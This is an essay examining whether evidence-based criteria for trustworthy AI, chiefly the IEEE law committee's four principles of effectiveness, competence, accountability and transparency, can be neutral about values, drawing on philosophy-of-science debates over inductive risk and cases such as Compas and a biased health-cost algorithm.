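# Can evidence-based criteria for trustworthy AI be neutral about values?

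## The criteria and the claim that they are neutral

Evidence-based criteria for trustworthy AI, or evidential criteria, are conditions that an AI system and the people who build and run it should meet before others rely on it. Unlike general appeals to ethics, they can be checked by gathering facts, such as test results, staff training records, or a document naming who answers for a mistake. Courts, police forces, employers and lenders already use software to rank, flag and recommend, and most of the people affected cannot examine the software themselves. It is not obvious that evidential criteria can give these people a ground for trust that does not depend on sharing anyone's politics or morals, although they seem to. Someone has to decide what a system should do and which mistakes matter before anyone can find that it works, and people who agree about every test result may still disagree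 about those decisions.

The law chapter of *Ethically Aligned Design* offers a well-developed set of such criteria. The book, whose first edition came out in 2019, is guidance from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that also writes technical standards. The IEEE's law committee was concerned with software that searches documents for a lawsuit, matches faces for the police or scores a defendant's risk of reoffending. It feared that legal systems might adopt such tools without knowing whether they work, or reject good ones out of blanket distrust. It cites the case of Eric Loomis. A Wisconsin judge sentenced him to six years in prison, relying in part on a risk score from a proprietary program called Compas. Neither the court nor Loomis learned how the program arrived at the score. The state's supreme court held in 2016 that this did not violate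 his right to due process.

### Informed trust and the four principles

The committee's answer is informed trust, which rests on "a reasoned evaluation of clear and accurate information" about how effective a system is and how competent its operators are. The committee compares this to flying or taking medicine. Passengers cannot inspect the engine, but they know that the aircraft and crew meet standards that reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The committee also counts the evaluation as a success if it leads to informed distrust.

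Four principles spell out what the information has to show. Each is a condition for bringing an AI system into a legal system:

- Effectiveness: adoption should rest on sound empirical evidence that the system is fit for its intended purpose.
- Competence: adoption should go ahead only if the creators specify the skills and knowledge that effective operation takes, and the operators meet those requirements.
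- Accountability: adoption should go ahead only if everyone who designs, develops, buys, deploys, operates or validates the system keeps clear lines of responsibility for its outcomes and is open to inquiries "as may be appropriate".
- Transparency: adoption should go ahead only if people with a stake in the results have access to "pertinent and appropriate information" about all those stages.

Words such as "sound", "pertinent" and "appropriate" already require judgement. The meaning of accountability also differs between IEEE texts. In the law chapter, it concerns people who answer for outcomes. In the IEEE article *Four Conditions for Building Trusted AI Systems* (2021), by Gabriela Bar, Gabriela Wiktorzak and Jeanna Matthews, it means that a system gives an unambiguous rationale for every decision, which is a formula taken from the book's general principles. Software that prints a reason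 beside each score could meet the article's definition and still leave nobody responsible for a wrongful detention.

The committee required its principles to be individually necessary and collectively sufficient for informed trust, globally applicable but culturally flexible, and possible for legal systems to put into practice. In *Principles for the Trustworthy Adoption of AI in Legal Systems* (2019), the committee's chair, Nicolas Economou, adds that they must cover the whole legal system and treat it as an institution accountable to the citizen, so that they do not become just a code of ethics for lawyers or judges. The project comes closest to claiming neutrality when Economou states its aim, a framework that would help lawyers, judges, policymakers and the public decide how far to trust AI "irrespective of legal system or cultural traditions".

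Calling the principles "individually necessary" is hard to reconcile with a remark on the same page of the chapter. The IEEE committee says there that where people already have a well-established measure of effectiveness, the other three principles can strengthen trust but "may not be necessary to establish" it. Read literally, the two statements contradict each other. A more charitable reading is that the set needs all four principles because, without competence for example, some use of AI in the legal system would go unguarded. This reading fits Economou's demand that the principles cover the whole system. But if the weight of each principle varies from case to case, someone has to set the weights, and the committee leaves that to policymakers and practitioners. They would have to judge, for example, how high a test score must be to excuse an untrained operator, because the test can't determine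 that.

### What the committee claims and what it leaves open

The book that contains the committee's chapter is openly about values. Its first general principle is respect for internationally recognised human rights, and its declared goal is human flourishing. The committee does not call its own four principles value-free. It makes a narrower claim in an endnote, that it chose to set them out without "taking a prior position" on where AI may or may not be acceptable in a legal system. In its view, people can trust a system's deployment if the system meets the "desired thresholds" on each principle, but not if nobody can put the principles into practice. Either finding then informs a public debate about how far to rely on AI, which the committee calls indispensable.

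So the four principles are meant to be sufficient for trust, but people can trust a system without approving of it. A citizen may be satisfied that a face-matching system works, that trained staff run it and that a named officer is accountable for it, and still not want the police to have it. The committee notes that competent use does not rule out bad ends, and gives the example of government surveillance that infringes human rights. The obstacle to such a system is the human-rights principle elsewhere in the book, which is clearly not neutral.

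The committee deliberately leaves implementation open. It says policies should fit a society's "traditions, norms, and values", its laws and the professional duties of its lawyers. Its sample table of who might see which kinds of information has a question mark in every cell but one. It says courts, rather than engineers, should decide what score a system has to reach in a given matter. The committee also declines to define fairness, and argues that its principles will yield information that lets people test a system "against any fairness criteria".

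That last promise is too broad. Nobody can check whether a system's errors fall more heavily on poor defendants if the people who ran the test never recorded income. People can use the information to judge a system only by the ideas of fairness that somebody had in mind when collecting it.

The best case for neutrality is that this openness reflects a division of labour. *Trustworthy Evidence for Trustworthy Technology* (Matthews, Hedin and Canellas, 2022), a paper from the IEEE's law committee and its American AI policy committee, sorts the questions about a system into three tiers. The top tier covers values, including what the technology is for and which ethical considerations it should respect. The middle tier contains the four principles, which are the conditions under which people can trust that the system serves those values. The bottom tier is evidence that the system meets those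 conditions. Ideally this evidence is "objective", by which Matthews and colleagues mean a statement of fact that takes little expert judgement to reach and about which competent people could not reasonably disagree. The IEEE has a separate standard for the top tier, IEEE 7000. According to the OECD's *Standard Model Process for Addressing Ethical Concerns during System Design* (2026), its purpose is to help organisations elicit and rank ethical values while they design a system.

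On this view, values enter at the top level and facts come from the bottom level, so two societies with different values can use the same test report. This view has some merit. Linna (2020), writing about AI in legal services, treats effectiveness as the first question because early testing could stop projects built on junk science, such as a revival of phrenology, the practice of reading character from skull shape. It is hard to think of a political outlook that benefits from software that does not work. But Linna adds that people may judge the same effective facial analysis differently when blind users rely on it than when governments use it for surveillance.

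It is less clear that the tiers can be kept separate. Matthews and colleagues list the buyer's definition of accuracy and the acceptable level and distribution of errors among questions about ends, but a tester needs the answers to decide whether a system passes. They also concede that some useful evidence involves a good deal of expert judgement and will not count as objective in their sense. In a column for Bloomberg Law, Economou and Eileen Lach, formerly the IEEE's general counsel, wrote that work remained after the book to settle what kinds of evidence amount to satisfactory proof of each principle, and which metrics and accreditations to use. If values enter the procedure below the top tier, they probably do so through these choices and judgements.

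### From criterion to verdict

In an invented example, a court wants software that flags defendants who are likely to miss their hearing. The supplier tests it on 1,000 past cases. The defendant missed the hearing in 100 of them, so the base rate, meaning the share of cases with the outcome being predicted, is 10 per cent. The software gives each defendant a score from 0 to 100, and the court flags everyone who scores above a chosen cut-off. A false positive is a flagged defendant who would have appeared, and a false negative is an unflagged defendant who does not appear.

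| | Cut-off at 60 | Cut-off at 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Missed the hearing, flagged | 70 | 45 |
| Missed the hearing, not flagged (false negatives) | 30 | 55 |
| Attended, flagged (false positives) | 80 | 15 |
| Attended, not flagged | 820 | 885 |
| Share of cases classified correctly | 89% | 93% |

The counts in the first four rows are the evidence. The last row applies a metric, which is a formula that turns test results into a score. Here the formula is the number of correct classifications divided by 1,000. The higher cut-off scores better on this metric. But software that flagged nobody would be right in 900 of the 1,000 cases, and its score of 90 per cent would be higher than the lower cut-off's, even though it would identify none of the people who stayed away. A court that cares about empty courtrooms may therefore want another metric.

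The evidence also doesn't determine the cut-off. Moving it from 60 to 80 spares 65 people a wrong flag but lets 25 more absentees through, and nothing in the table shows how to weigh one error against the other. The IEEE committee wants an accurate legal system to minimise both kinds of error. Better software can reduce both, but once the court has its software, moving the cut-off reduces one kind only by increasing the other.

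A missed hearing is also a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the court wants to know. If the court is worried about flight, the proxy is rough, because an absence is recorded the same way whether the person overslept or left the country.

Between the principle that the software should be effective and the verdict that this court can trust it, then, people have to take a number of steps:

1. Purpose: someone decides what the software is for, whether that is to detain people or to send them a reminder.
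2. Metric: someone picks the formula, and with it what counts as doing well.
3. Cut-off: someone sets the score above which the court acts.
4. Standard of evidence: someone decides how strong the proof must be, for instance whether 1,000 old cases from one city are enough.
5. Qualification: someone decides which skills a clerk or judge needs in order to use the score, and how to test for them.
6. Answerability: someone decides who answers for a wrong flag, to whom, and with what consequences.
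7. Standard-setting: some body writes the earlier answers into a standard that other courts then adopt.

The steps need not happen in this order. A standard may set the metric long before any court considers its purpose. Facts are relevant to every step, and the question is whether facts alone can settle any of them.

### Three meanings of "neutral"

People can mean quite different things when they call criteria like these neutral or deny that they are, and much of the disagreement comes from switching between these meanings.

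The most demanding claim, value-free neutrality, is that non-epistemic values play no part in getting from the criterion to the verdict. Non-epistemic values are moral, political or practical, unlike values such as accuracy or consistency, which bear only on truth. Value-free neutrality resembles what philosophers of science call the value-free ideal. It is false if any step requires a non-epistemic value, even if nobody objects to that value.

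Uncontested neutrality is the claim that the criteria depend on values, but only on values that informed people share. Rejecting phrenology, for example, depends on at least one value, the wish not to harm people for no reason, and nobody campaigns against it. To refute the claim, a critic has to find a contested value choice, meaning one that requires a non-epistemic value and on which informed people disagree. Showing this takes evidence about whether people disagree, and the answer can differ between fields. The IEEE committee reports a working consensus on two metrics, recall and precision, for software that searches documents in litigation, but no consensus on how to measure software that informs sentencing.

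In *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 43 papers from the two main conferences on AI ethics and concluded that trustworthiness is "a contested concept shaped by those with the power to define it". Because they reviewed academic writing about the concept, their work gives a reason to expect disputes over the definition, but it cannot show that the people who have to use a particular metric or cut-off disagree about it.

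The weakest claim is declared neutrality, under which disputed values can enter the criteria and the only requirement is that whoever chooses them says so. If the supplier publishes the whole table above, readers can reach their own verdicts, whether they fear wrongful flags or absconders. Bar, Wiktorzak and Matthews lean towards this view in their article for the IEEE. They want the process of defining the standards to be transparent too, and complain that programmers too often settle the trade-offs out of public view.

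Declared neutrality may not deserve the name, since a judge who announces a bias is still biased. Each defendant is also subject to a single cut-off, however many the supplier publishes. Certificates add a practical difficulty. Economou hoped that standards and certifications would become a "currency of trust", and people accept a currency without asking how the issuer set its value. A certificate marked only "effective" leaves out the choices that declared neutrality requires someone to disclose.

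An argument against one of these claims may leave the others untouched. If accepting any finding always requires a value judgement, value-free neutrality is impossible, but everybody might share that judgement. If people disagree about a cut-off, uncontested neutrality fails there, but it may still be possible to state the choice openly. The sections below test all three claims against the steps from purpose to standard-setting.

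## The philosophical dispute over values in accepting a claim

Since the 1950s, philosophers have disagreed over whether a scientist can judge that evidence supports a hypothesis without relying on moral or political values. A tester who declares a program effective makes the same kind of judgement, using the program's results on some cases to make a claim about others.

### What the value-free ideal allows

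*In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz, 2013) defines the ideal as the view that non-epistemic values should not be a basis for justifying scientific findings. The ideal is narrower than its name suggests. Its defenders accept that a laboratory may study malaria because malaria kills children, refuse to run an experiment because it would be cruel, and give its results to a government that has political uses for them. They object only when moral or political values help to settle whether the evidence supports a finding.

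The value-free ideal allows epistemic values even in accepting a claim. In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, Douglas traces how philosophers came to this position. In response to the cultural conflicts of the 1930s and 1940s, they separated how scientists come up with an idea from how they justify it, and tried to keep only the justification free of cultural influence. They then found that they could not keep every value out of justification, because scientists prefer theories that are accurate, consistent and simple, and such preferences are values of a sort. "Value-free" came to mean free of all values except these epistemic ones.

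Showing that scientists fall short of the value-free ideal is not enough to refute it. In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, which brings the debate to machine learning, Johnson therefore asks whether even a superhuman engineer with no selfish interests could build an algorithm without relying on non-epistemic values.

The ideal also covers less than a criterion for trustworthy AI does. It doesn't cover the decision about what the court's software is for, so it could be sound even if every AI criterion involves values at some stage. A sound ideal would still help the criteria, because people with opposed politics could accept the same finding about how the software performs.

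### Rudner's argument from the cost of error

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, thought that most attacks on the ideal were feeble. Critics pointed out that it takes a value judgement to have science at all or to pick one problem over another, and that scientists are human and have their prejudices. Defenders could answer that such choices come before the scientific work begins, and that prejudice is a fault to reduce. Rudner wanted to find a value judgement inside the work itself. His argument runs as follows:

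1. Scientists, in their role as scientists, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. No amount of evidence completely verifies a hypothesis.
3. A scientist who accepts one must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong is "strong enough" depends on how bad, morally, a mistake would be.
5. So scientists, in their role as scientists, make value judgements.

In his example, we would demand a high degree of confidence before accepting that a drug does not contain a lethal quantity of a toxic ingredient, because a mistake could kill people. We would accept on much weaker evidence that a batch of machine-stamped belt buckles has no defects. Johnson gives a similar example about software that recognises human shapes. An accuracy of 75 per cent is a nuisance but acceptable if the program switches on the lights in an office, but its engineers should demand near perfection if it stops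 a self-driving car from hitting pedestrians.

Rudner thought the point was general. Anyone who runs a statistical test has to choose a significance level, which sets how often the test will indicate an effect when there is none. He also wondered how probable the Manhattan Project scientists had required it to be that the first atomic explosion would not cause an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they had not required a higher probability.

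Carl Hempel later introduced the term inductive risk for the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one on incomplete evidence, and philosophers now call Rudner's reasoning the argument from inductive risk. In this argument, the moral stakes affect only how much evidence to require. Wanting the drug to be safe does not give someone more reason to believe that it is. Rudner concluded that objectivity requires scientists at least to become precise about the value judgements they make, which comes close to declared neutrality.

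### Jeffrey's reply: report a probability and accept nothing

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgement, and concluded that scientists should not accept hypotheses. He imagined testing a sample from a lot of polio vaccine to estimate the probability that the whole lot is free of active virus. Whether that probability is high enough depends on who will receive the vaccine. It might be high enough for pet monkeys but not for children, and the hypothesis "this vaccine is free from active polio virus" does not specify who the recipients are.

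Jeffrey's rule for decisions is to multiply the value of each outcome by its probability, add up the results and choose the action with the higher total. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the lot has a 99 per cent chance of being clean, that a clean dose is worth 1 unit to whoever receives it, and that a contaminated dose costs 10 units for a monkey and 1,000 for a child. If doing nothing counts as zero, the totals are:

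- Monkey: 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 10 = 0.89, so the vet should go ahead.
- Child: 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −9.01, so the doctor should not.

No single decision to accept or reject the hypothesis suits both the doctor, who needs stronger evidence, and the vet, who can act on less. Applying the strictest standard to everybody gives the wrong answer wherever less is at stake. Jeffrey's solution was to give both of them the 99 per cent probability and let each decide. The three-tier scheme of Matthews and colleagues relies on a similar division of labour.

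Rudner anticipated this reply. He wrote that a scientist who reports a probability of 99 per cent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 99 per cent. That hypothesis could also be wrong, so the scientist must still decide how much evidence is enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept any hypotheses, including those about probabilities. According to Johnson, later defenders of the ideal add that having a degree of confidence is a state, not an act of acceptance.

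But publishing a degree of confidence, unlike having one, is an act that can harm people. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele thinks critics were right to fault Rudner's original argument, but revives his conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers, partly by separating private decisions from public ones. A tester may privately waver between 28 and 33 per cent as a defendant's chance of missing a hearing. If the court detains people at 30 per cent or above, the figure the tester publishes determines whether the defendant goes home.

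Jeffrey was less confident in his view than its later reputation suggests. He admitted that it needs a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines probabilities, which nobody had, and that it does not resemble ordinary science. Physics textbooks, for example, list Maxwell's equations as laws without giving a degree of confirmation. He granted that these problems might be fatal to his view, but denied that they could save the view that scientists accept hypotheses.

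Jeffrey's view might seem to fit software better than people, since a program can print a probability for every case without accepting any claim. Johnson considers this defence for Compas, the risk-scoring program in the Loomis case. Its maker's guide places the score at an assessment stage and leaves interpretation and planning to practitioners. She answers that most machine-learning programs go on to classify people or trigger decisions, and that analyses have found that risk scores sway judges. Although the judges' deference does not by itself make calculating a score a value judgement, it means that errors in the score harm people, so someone has to decide how much checking is enough before releasing it.

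### Levi's reply: inquiry has its own standards of caution

Isaac Levi, replying to Rudner in 1960, agreed that scientists accept hypotheses but disputed that moral stakes must set the standard. Audi (1982) gives the core of Levi's case in *On the Moral Neutrality of Scientific Acceptance*. A person can accept a hypothesis without any practical objective, so accepting it is not the same as choosing to act on it. The minimum probability for acceptance may come from the canons of inference, the general rules of reasoning to which scientists commit themselves, rather than from the investigator's own preferences. Once scientists have committed to these rules, they need no further value judgement each time they accept a hypothesis.

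Audi largely sides with Levi. In his view, adopting a standard of acceptance involves evaluation, but Rudner never showed that the evaluation has to be moral. Researchers want to believe truths and avoid falsehoods, and they can trade one aim against the other without thinking of patients or defendants. Audi also holds that someone can accept a claim before being ready to trust it. In his version of the drug case, a scientist accepts that the drug is not toxic but still decides against its general use until there is more evidence.

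That sentence makes it awkward to use Levi's reply to defend criteria for trustworthy AI, because those criteria are meant to tell people when they may rely on a system. If a tester can accept that the court's software is effective while leaving open whether anyone should act on it, the tester has kept values out by not telling the court whether it may rely on the software.

The canons may also be too loose to settle which hypotheses to accept. According to Audi, Levi left it open in 1960 whether they set the same minimum for every investigator. If they don't, two competent testers could follow the rules and reach opposite verdicts on the same data. A simple numerical rule runs into a different problem, the lottery paradox. Suppose the rule is to accept any hypothesis with a probability of at least 99.9 per cent. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, the rule requires us to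 accept, for each ticket, that it will lose, although one of them will win.

### Betz's reply: hedge the claim

Betz argues that scientists should weaken their claims until nobody could reasonably doubt them. They can give a range, say that something is possible, or make a claim conditional on an assumption. Unlike Jeffrey, Betz doesn't require them to give a probability.

In the court example, the software with its cut-off at 60 flagged 70 of the 100 absentees. The claim that it catches 70 per cent of absentees could easily be wrong next year. It is much safer to claim that it catches between 60 and 78 per cent, provided that next year's defendants resemble last year's. That range is the 95 per cent confidence interval, and at 99 per cent confidence it widens to between 57 and 80 per cent. The tester still has to choose how much doubt to leave, but can publish both ranges so that readers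 don't have to rely on that choice.

Critics can object that "reasonable doubt" reintroduces moral values. Criminal courts set that standard high because most people think it worse to convict the innocent than to acquit the guilty. Betz could concede this without much damage to his argument. If a scientist hedges a claim so well that everyone would rely on it, whatever errors they fear most, then disagreement about values no longer affects whether they accept it. But this would be only uncontested neutrality, which is weaker than the neutrality described by the value-free ideal.

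Hedging also makes a claim less informative. It is beyond reasonable doubt that the software catches between 5 and 99 per cent of absentees, but that claim is too vague to use. The tester has to settle on a claim somewhere between that one and a more precise one that risks being wrong. Magnus (2018) discusses the suggestion that a person faced with two options might flip a coin instead of weighing values. Flipping a coin would let the tester avoid the value judgement, but few people would trust a test decided that way.

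Most philosophers of science remain unconvinced by such defences. Brown reviews many recent ones, finds that they generally fail, and describes a near-consensus that the ideal is untenable. Still, the number of recent defences suggests that the matter isn't closed.

### Douglas on choices made during a study

Jeffrey, Levi and Betz focus on what a scientist says at the end of a study. In 2000 Heather Douglas argued that inductive risk arises much earlier, when researchers choose a method, describe their data and interpret their results. Her examples come from research on dioxin, a toxic chemical. In one study, researchers dosed rats with dioxin for two years, then examined slides of their liver tissue for cancerous lesions.

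Pathologists studying dioxin sometimes can't tell whether a slide shows cancer. Counting the doubtful slides as cancer makes dioxin look more dangerous and risks burdening industry with needless regulation, while counting them as healthy risks leaving the public exposed. Statisticians calculate a probability from these counts, so reporting the probability does not avoid the pathologists' decisions. A clerk who codes the court's 1,000 old cases makes the same kind of decision. The clerk must decide whether a defendant who arrived at three o'clock for a nine o'clock hearing missed it, and the software's test score depends on the answer.

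The natural defence is to hedge here as well, by reporting the results with and without the doubtful slides. This works for one or two choices, but ten choices with two options each give 1,024 versions of the study. No court will read them all, so somebody has to decide which versions matter.

Douglas limits the influence of values in science by distinguishing a direct role, in which a value is itself a reason for a choice, from an indirect role, in which it helps to decide whether the evidence is sufficient given the harm an error would do. Values may play a direct role when scientists choose a topic or rule out a cruel experiment, but only an indirect one when they judge evidence. Otherwise a manufacturer could dismiss signs of cancer because it disliked regulation, which would be wishful thinking. By the same rule, a supplier cannot cite the benefits to courts as evidence that its software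 is effective, but a court may ask for more evidence because a wrong flag could send someone to jail.

### Longino and Johnson on underdetermination

Another argument against the ideal rests on what philosophers call underdetermination, the fact that any finite set of data fits more than one hypothesis. This argument does not depend on how harmful an error would be. The court's records might show that defendants who live far away miss more hearings. That fits the hypothesis that distance keeps people away, but also the hypothesis that the buses were unreliable that year. The two hypotheses lead to different predictions for next year, and no one can choose between them from these records alone.

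Something besides the data must therefore narrow the choice. A standard answer is Thomas Kuhn's list of theoretical virtues: accuracy, consistency, breadth of scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Defenders of the value-free ideal count these as epistemic, so in their view a scientist who uses only these virtues stays within the ideal.

Helen Longino challenged that classification in the 1990s, as Johnson describes. She drew a rival list of values from feminist philosophy of science, including empirical adequacy, novelty, applicability to human needs and "ontological heterogeneity", roughly a willingness to recognise many kinds of thing instead of treating one as the standard. Her list favours theories that depart from what scientists already accept, rather than theories that agree with it, as Kuhn's does. Where accepted theories have ignored women, preferring new theories that are consistent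 with them helps that neglect continue. Longino argues that in such cases a preference for consistency is no less political than a preference for novelty, and that nobody can clearly separate epistemic values from other values.

Johnson finds two arguments here. The justification argument is that a scientist who prefers one list to the other needs a reason, and the reason will involve social or political values. The constitutive argument is that even a virtue that seems pure takes on the political values of the context in which it is used. Her example is the sleeping pill Ambien, which American regulators approved in 1992. The trials did not account for average differences in metabolism between men and women, and the recommended dose was the same for both. Twenty years later, research on impaired driving found that doctors had been prescribing women nearly twice the dose they should take.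 Johnson attributes the mistake to a preference for simplicity in a society that treats the male body as the norm.

Johnson then applies both arguments to machine learning. An engineer who picks a simple model over a flexible one has to justify the choice, and will probably appeal to what the program is for and where people will use it. The engineer also needs a loss function, the formula that sets the penalty for each error during training. If the formula is meant to approximate real losses, it reflects whatever makes those losses matter to people. She concludes that algorithms built for real-world use cannot be value-free, even in principle.

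The Ambien case supports Johnson's constitutive argument less than it seems to. The trials led to the wrong dose for many women, which researchers eventually discovered by measurement. That looks like a failure by ordinary epistemic standards, caused by social habits. To establish the argument, Johnson needs a case in which scientists apply those standards well and still import the politics. The two lists also share the virtue that matters most for a claim of effectiveness, since Kuhn's "accuracy" and Longino's "empirical adequacy" both mean that a theory fits the observations.

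However, agreement on accuracy as a goal does not settle much. Johnson writes that "there's no such thing as accuracy neat". In *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, Ratti (2026) makes a similar point about all the technical virtues of these systems. Developers have to specify each virtue and then rank it against others. For example, they can measure a program's use of computing resources by elapsed time, the number of arithmetic operations or the number of passes through the training data. If they want data that are both representative and of high quality, they may have to choose between the two when the records from a poorly served area are full of gaps. Even people who care only about epistemic values would have to make these choices, and could make them differently.

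### Sterkenburg's reply from the design of algorithms

Sterkenburg, in *Values in Machine Learning* (revised December 2025), thinks Johnson moves too quickly from underdetermination to values. He divides a learning algorithm into a general rule for learning and a set of assumptions about the subject at hand. One common rule is to pick the model in a given class that makes the fewest errors on the training data. Theorists have proved that this model will probably do almost as well as the best one in the class, provided the class is not too complex and the training cases are a large enough sample drawn independently from the same source as future cases.

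Results known as no-free-lunch theorems prove that no class of models suits every possible situation. Engineers must therefore make assumptions that go beyond the data, but these can be about what the world is like rather than what would be good. Sterkenburg's example is a neural network that Yann LeCun and colleagues built in 1989 to read handwritten digits in postcodes. They designed it on the assumption that a detector for a feature such as an edge will be useful all over an image if it is useful in one part. They had a good epistemic reason for this assumption, since it is true of images of digits.

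Sterkenburg identifies several gaps in the argument. David Hume argued that nothing ultimately justifies reasoning from past cases to new ones. If he was right, political values cannot justify it either, so the lack of justification is no special reason to bring them in. It is also not obvious that an assumption about digits is a "value". Although Johnson stresses that people design algorithms in a particular social setting, an engineer in any setting can adopt a general learning rule for reasons that theorists worked out elsewhere.

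Yet Sterkenburg ultimately agrees that non-epistemic judgements are inevitable in practice. LeCun's team could not train their network by simply counting mistakes. The training method needed a smoother formula, so they used the average squared error. They also had to pick starting values for the network's connections. They made these choices for practical reasons, and considerations of truth alone did not determine what they chose. Sterkenburg bases his conclusion on such details rather than on a general philosophical argument. He largely sets aside Rudner's argument, though he notes that philosophers generally consider it the strongest one.

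This defeats value-free neutrality, since practical values count as non-epistemic. It weakens uncontested neutrality much less, because the use of squared error is not a matter of public dispute. Sterkenburg leaves open whether convenience belongs with social and ethical values, and admits that few social or ethical values appear in his analysis because it focuses so narrowly on the learning step. In the court's software, the choice of formula could become contentious immediately, because the formula might treat a wrong flag and a missed absentee as equally bad.

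### Causes, motives and justifications

Part of the dispute arises because people use "value-laden" to mean several different things. Zina Ward proposed a way of separating these meanings in 2021, and Sterkenburg adopts it. Values can be causes or effects of a choice, motivate the chooser, or justify the choice.

The claim that science is value-laden is trivial if it is only about causes and effects. Somebody funded the research because they wanted something, so values are among the causes of every later step, and any error with practical consequences affects things that people value. The court's software exists because someone wanted fewer missed hearings, and its mistakes hurt people. Both statements would be true even if the test report were flawless. Many popular arguments make only this kind of claim, such as the argument that algorithms must reflect human values because humans make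 them. The remark by Mehrotra and colleagues that powerful people shape the concept of trustworthiness is also, taken alone, a claim about causes.

Motives are more informative, but the motive for a choice can differ from what justifies it. Ward's example is a politician who votes to expand healthcare for the elderly because he owns a nursing-home company and wants the money. The policy may still be justified as a remedy for inequality. Similarly, a supplier may test its software carefully only because it wants a contract. An auditor should know about the contract because it is a reason to check the supplier's test figures, but it does not show that the figures are wrong or that accepting them depends on a commercial value.

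The value-free ideal concerns justification, so only an argument about justification can refute it. Rudner offers such an argument, holding that a scientist who has to defend a standard of evidence must at some point cite how bad a mistake would be. Johnson's justification argument has the same form, but it depends on the premise that epistemic reasons alone cannot complete the justification, so social reasons are needed. Sterkenburg disputes this premise.

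### What follows for "this system is effective"

How far these arguments apply depends on what the tester claims. At one extreme, the tester reports only that 70 out of 100 absentees were flagged. This is not a claim about future cases, so Rudner's argument barely applies. Douglas's argument still applies, because someone had to decide which defendants counted as absent.

A hedged prediction goes further. Suppose the tester says that the software will catch between 60 and 78 per cent of absentees if future defendants resemble past ones. Jeffrey and Betz are most convincing here, since a defence lawyer and a prosecutor could both use the figure without agreeing on anything else. Underdetermination arises because the data do not settle what counts as resembling past defendants. Future defendants will be like them in some respects and unlike them in others, and the tester has to judge which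 respects affect attendance. That judgement is mainly about how people behave, and Sterkenburg gives good grounds for thinking that the reasons for it can be epistemic.

If the tester states without hedging that the software is effective, a court that reads this verdict will take it as permission to rely on the software. The tester therefore has to decide whether the evidence is good enough for that, and Rudner's argument applies in full. Jeffrey would have the tester withhold the verdict, and Levi would separate it from any decision to act. Either approach keeps the tester neutral but leaves the court to make the value judgement.

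None of these arguments establishes that the values they involve are in dispute. Almost everyone agrees that poisoning patients is worse than discarding a safe batch of medicine, so Rudner's drug example refutes value-free neutrality but not uncontested neutrality. People are less likely to agree on how many wrongful flags a court should tolerate to avoid one missed hearing. Whether they disagree is a factual question that has to be answered separately for each choice, beginning with the choice of what the software is supposed to be effective at.

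## Effectiveness: deciding what the system is for

A court that uses software to flag defendants likely to miss their hearings could text them reminders or jail them until the hearing. The software and its test results would be the same in both cases, but it might be effective for one purpose and not the other. A reminder helps people who forget dates but doesn't stop people who plan to leave the country. To send reminders, the court needs software that finds the defendants who would miss the hearing without a message but attend with one, and a program that is good at predicting absence in general may be bad at that.

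After choosing a purpose, the court still has to define success before a tester can measure it. Success might be better attendance or fewer arrest warrants. The court then needs a proxy that appears in its records, such as a clerk's note that the defendant was present. It also has to decide which side effects count against the software, such as the risk that someone who shares the defendant's phone will see a text about a criminal charge.

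### Fitness for purpose

The IEEE law committee wants tests of effectiveness to measure a general "fitness for purpose", meaning that a system solves a real problem and remains practical once people have considered its side effects. The committee says it means what software developers call validation, which checks a program against its real use, rather than verification, which checks it against a narrow requirement. Its example is a herbicide, which is effective in this sense only if it kills the weeds without harming other plants, the person who sprays it or the environment.

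The side effects the committee mentions for AI include harm to privacy and fairness. When testers report to the general public, the committee also wants them to consider a "contextual purpose", which is to preserve values such as human rights and dignity. A surveillance system that violates human rights would then fail on effectiveness as well as on the book's human-rights principle. The broad definition also blurs the distinction between Matthews and colleagues' three tiers, because testers who use it can't measure effectiveness without relying on the values in the top tier.

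A narrow definition would avoid the problem. A herbicide would be effective if it killed the weeds, and any harm to the person spraying it would go into a separate report. People who disagree about pesticides could agree that this one works, since they would only have to count dead weeds. But because the finding would leave out the harm to the person spraying, it would give them little reason to use the herbicide. The committee needs the broad definition because it wants the evidence to support a balanced judgement about whether to adopt a system.

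Testers have to know which harms count and how much. Suppose one herbicide kills 95 per cent of the weeds and 2 per cent of the crop, while another kills 80 per cent of the weeds and none of the crop. Which one is fitter for its purpose depends on how much the farmer loses from surviving weeds and from dead crop. Even "weed" only means a plant that somebody doesn't want, and a beekeeper may want the clover that a farmer would kill. According to the committee, circumstances determine which side effects matter. For example, false positives rarely raise acute ethical issues in a document search, but they do in sentencing. Few people would dispute that comparison, but it is harder to say how much loss of privacy would make an accurate face-matching system unfit for its purpose, and the committee offers no scale for deciding.

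### Cost as a proxy for medical need

People can agree on a purpose and still choose a proxy that defeats it. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found an example in American health care, described in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. Many American health systems run programmes that give extra help to patients with complex illnesses. Places are limited, so the health systems buy software that scores patients by risk. In this case, according to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, patients above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and doctors were asked to consider those above the 55th.

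The software predicted each patient's future health-care costs. The researchers compared its scores with patients' health records and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score, with more signs of uncontrolled illness. Among patients with very high scores, Black patients had 26.3 per cent more chronic illnesses than white patients, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*.

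In a simulation described in NIHCM's *Research Insights*, the researchers then replaced patients above the risk threshold with less healthy Black patients from below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the Black share of those receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

The cause was unequal access to care. Health systems had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, and the software treated low spending as low need. But its stated task was to predict costs, and *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* points out that such models did this equally well for both groups. A tester who thought the software's purpose was to predict costs would have passed it.

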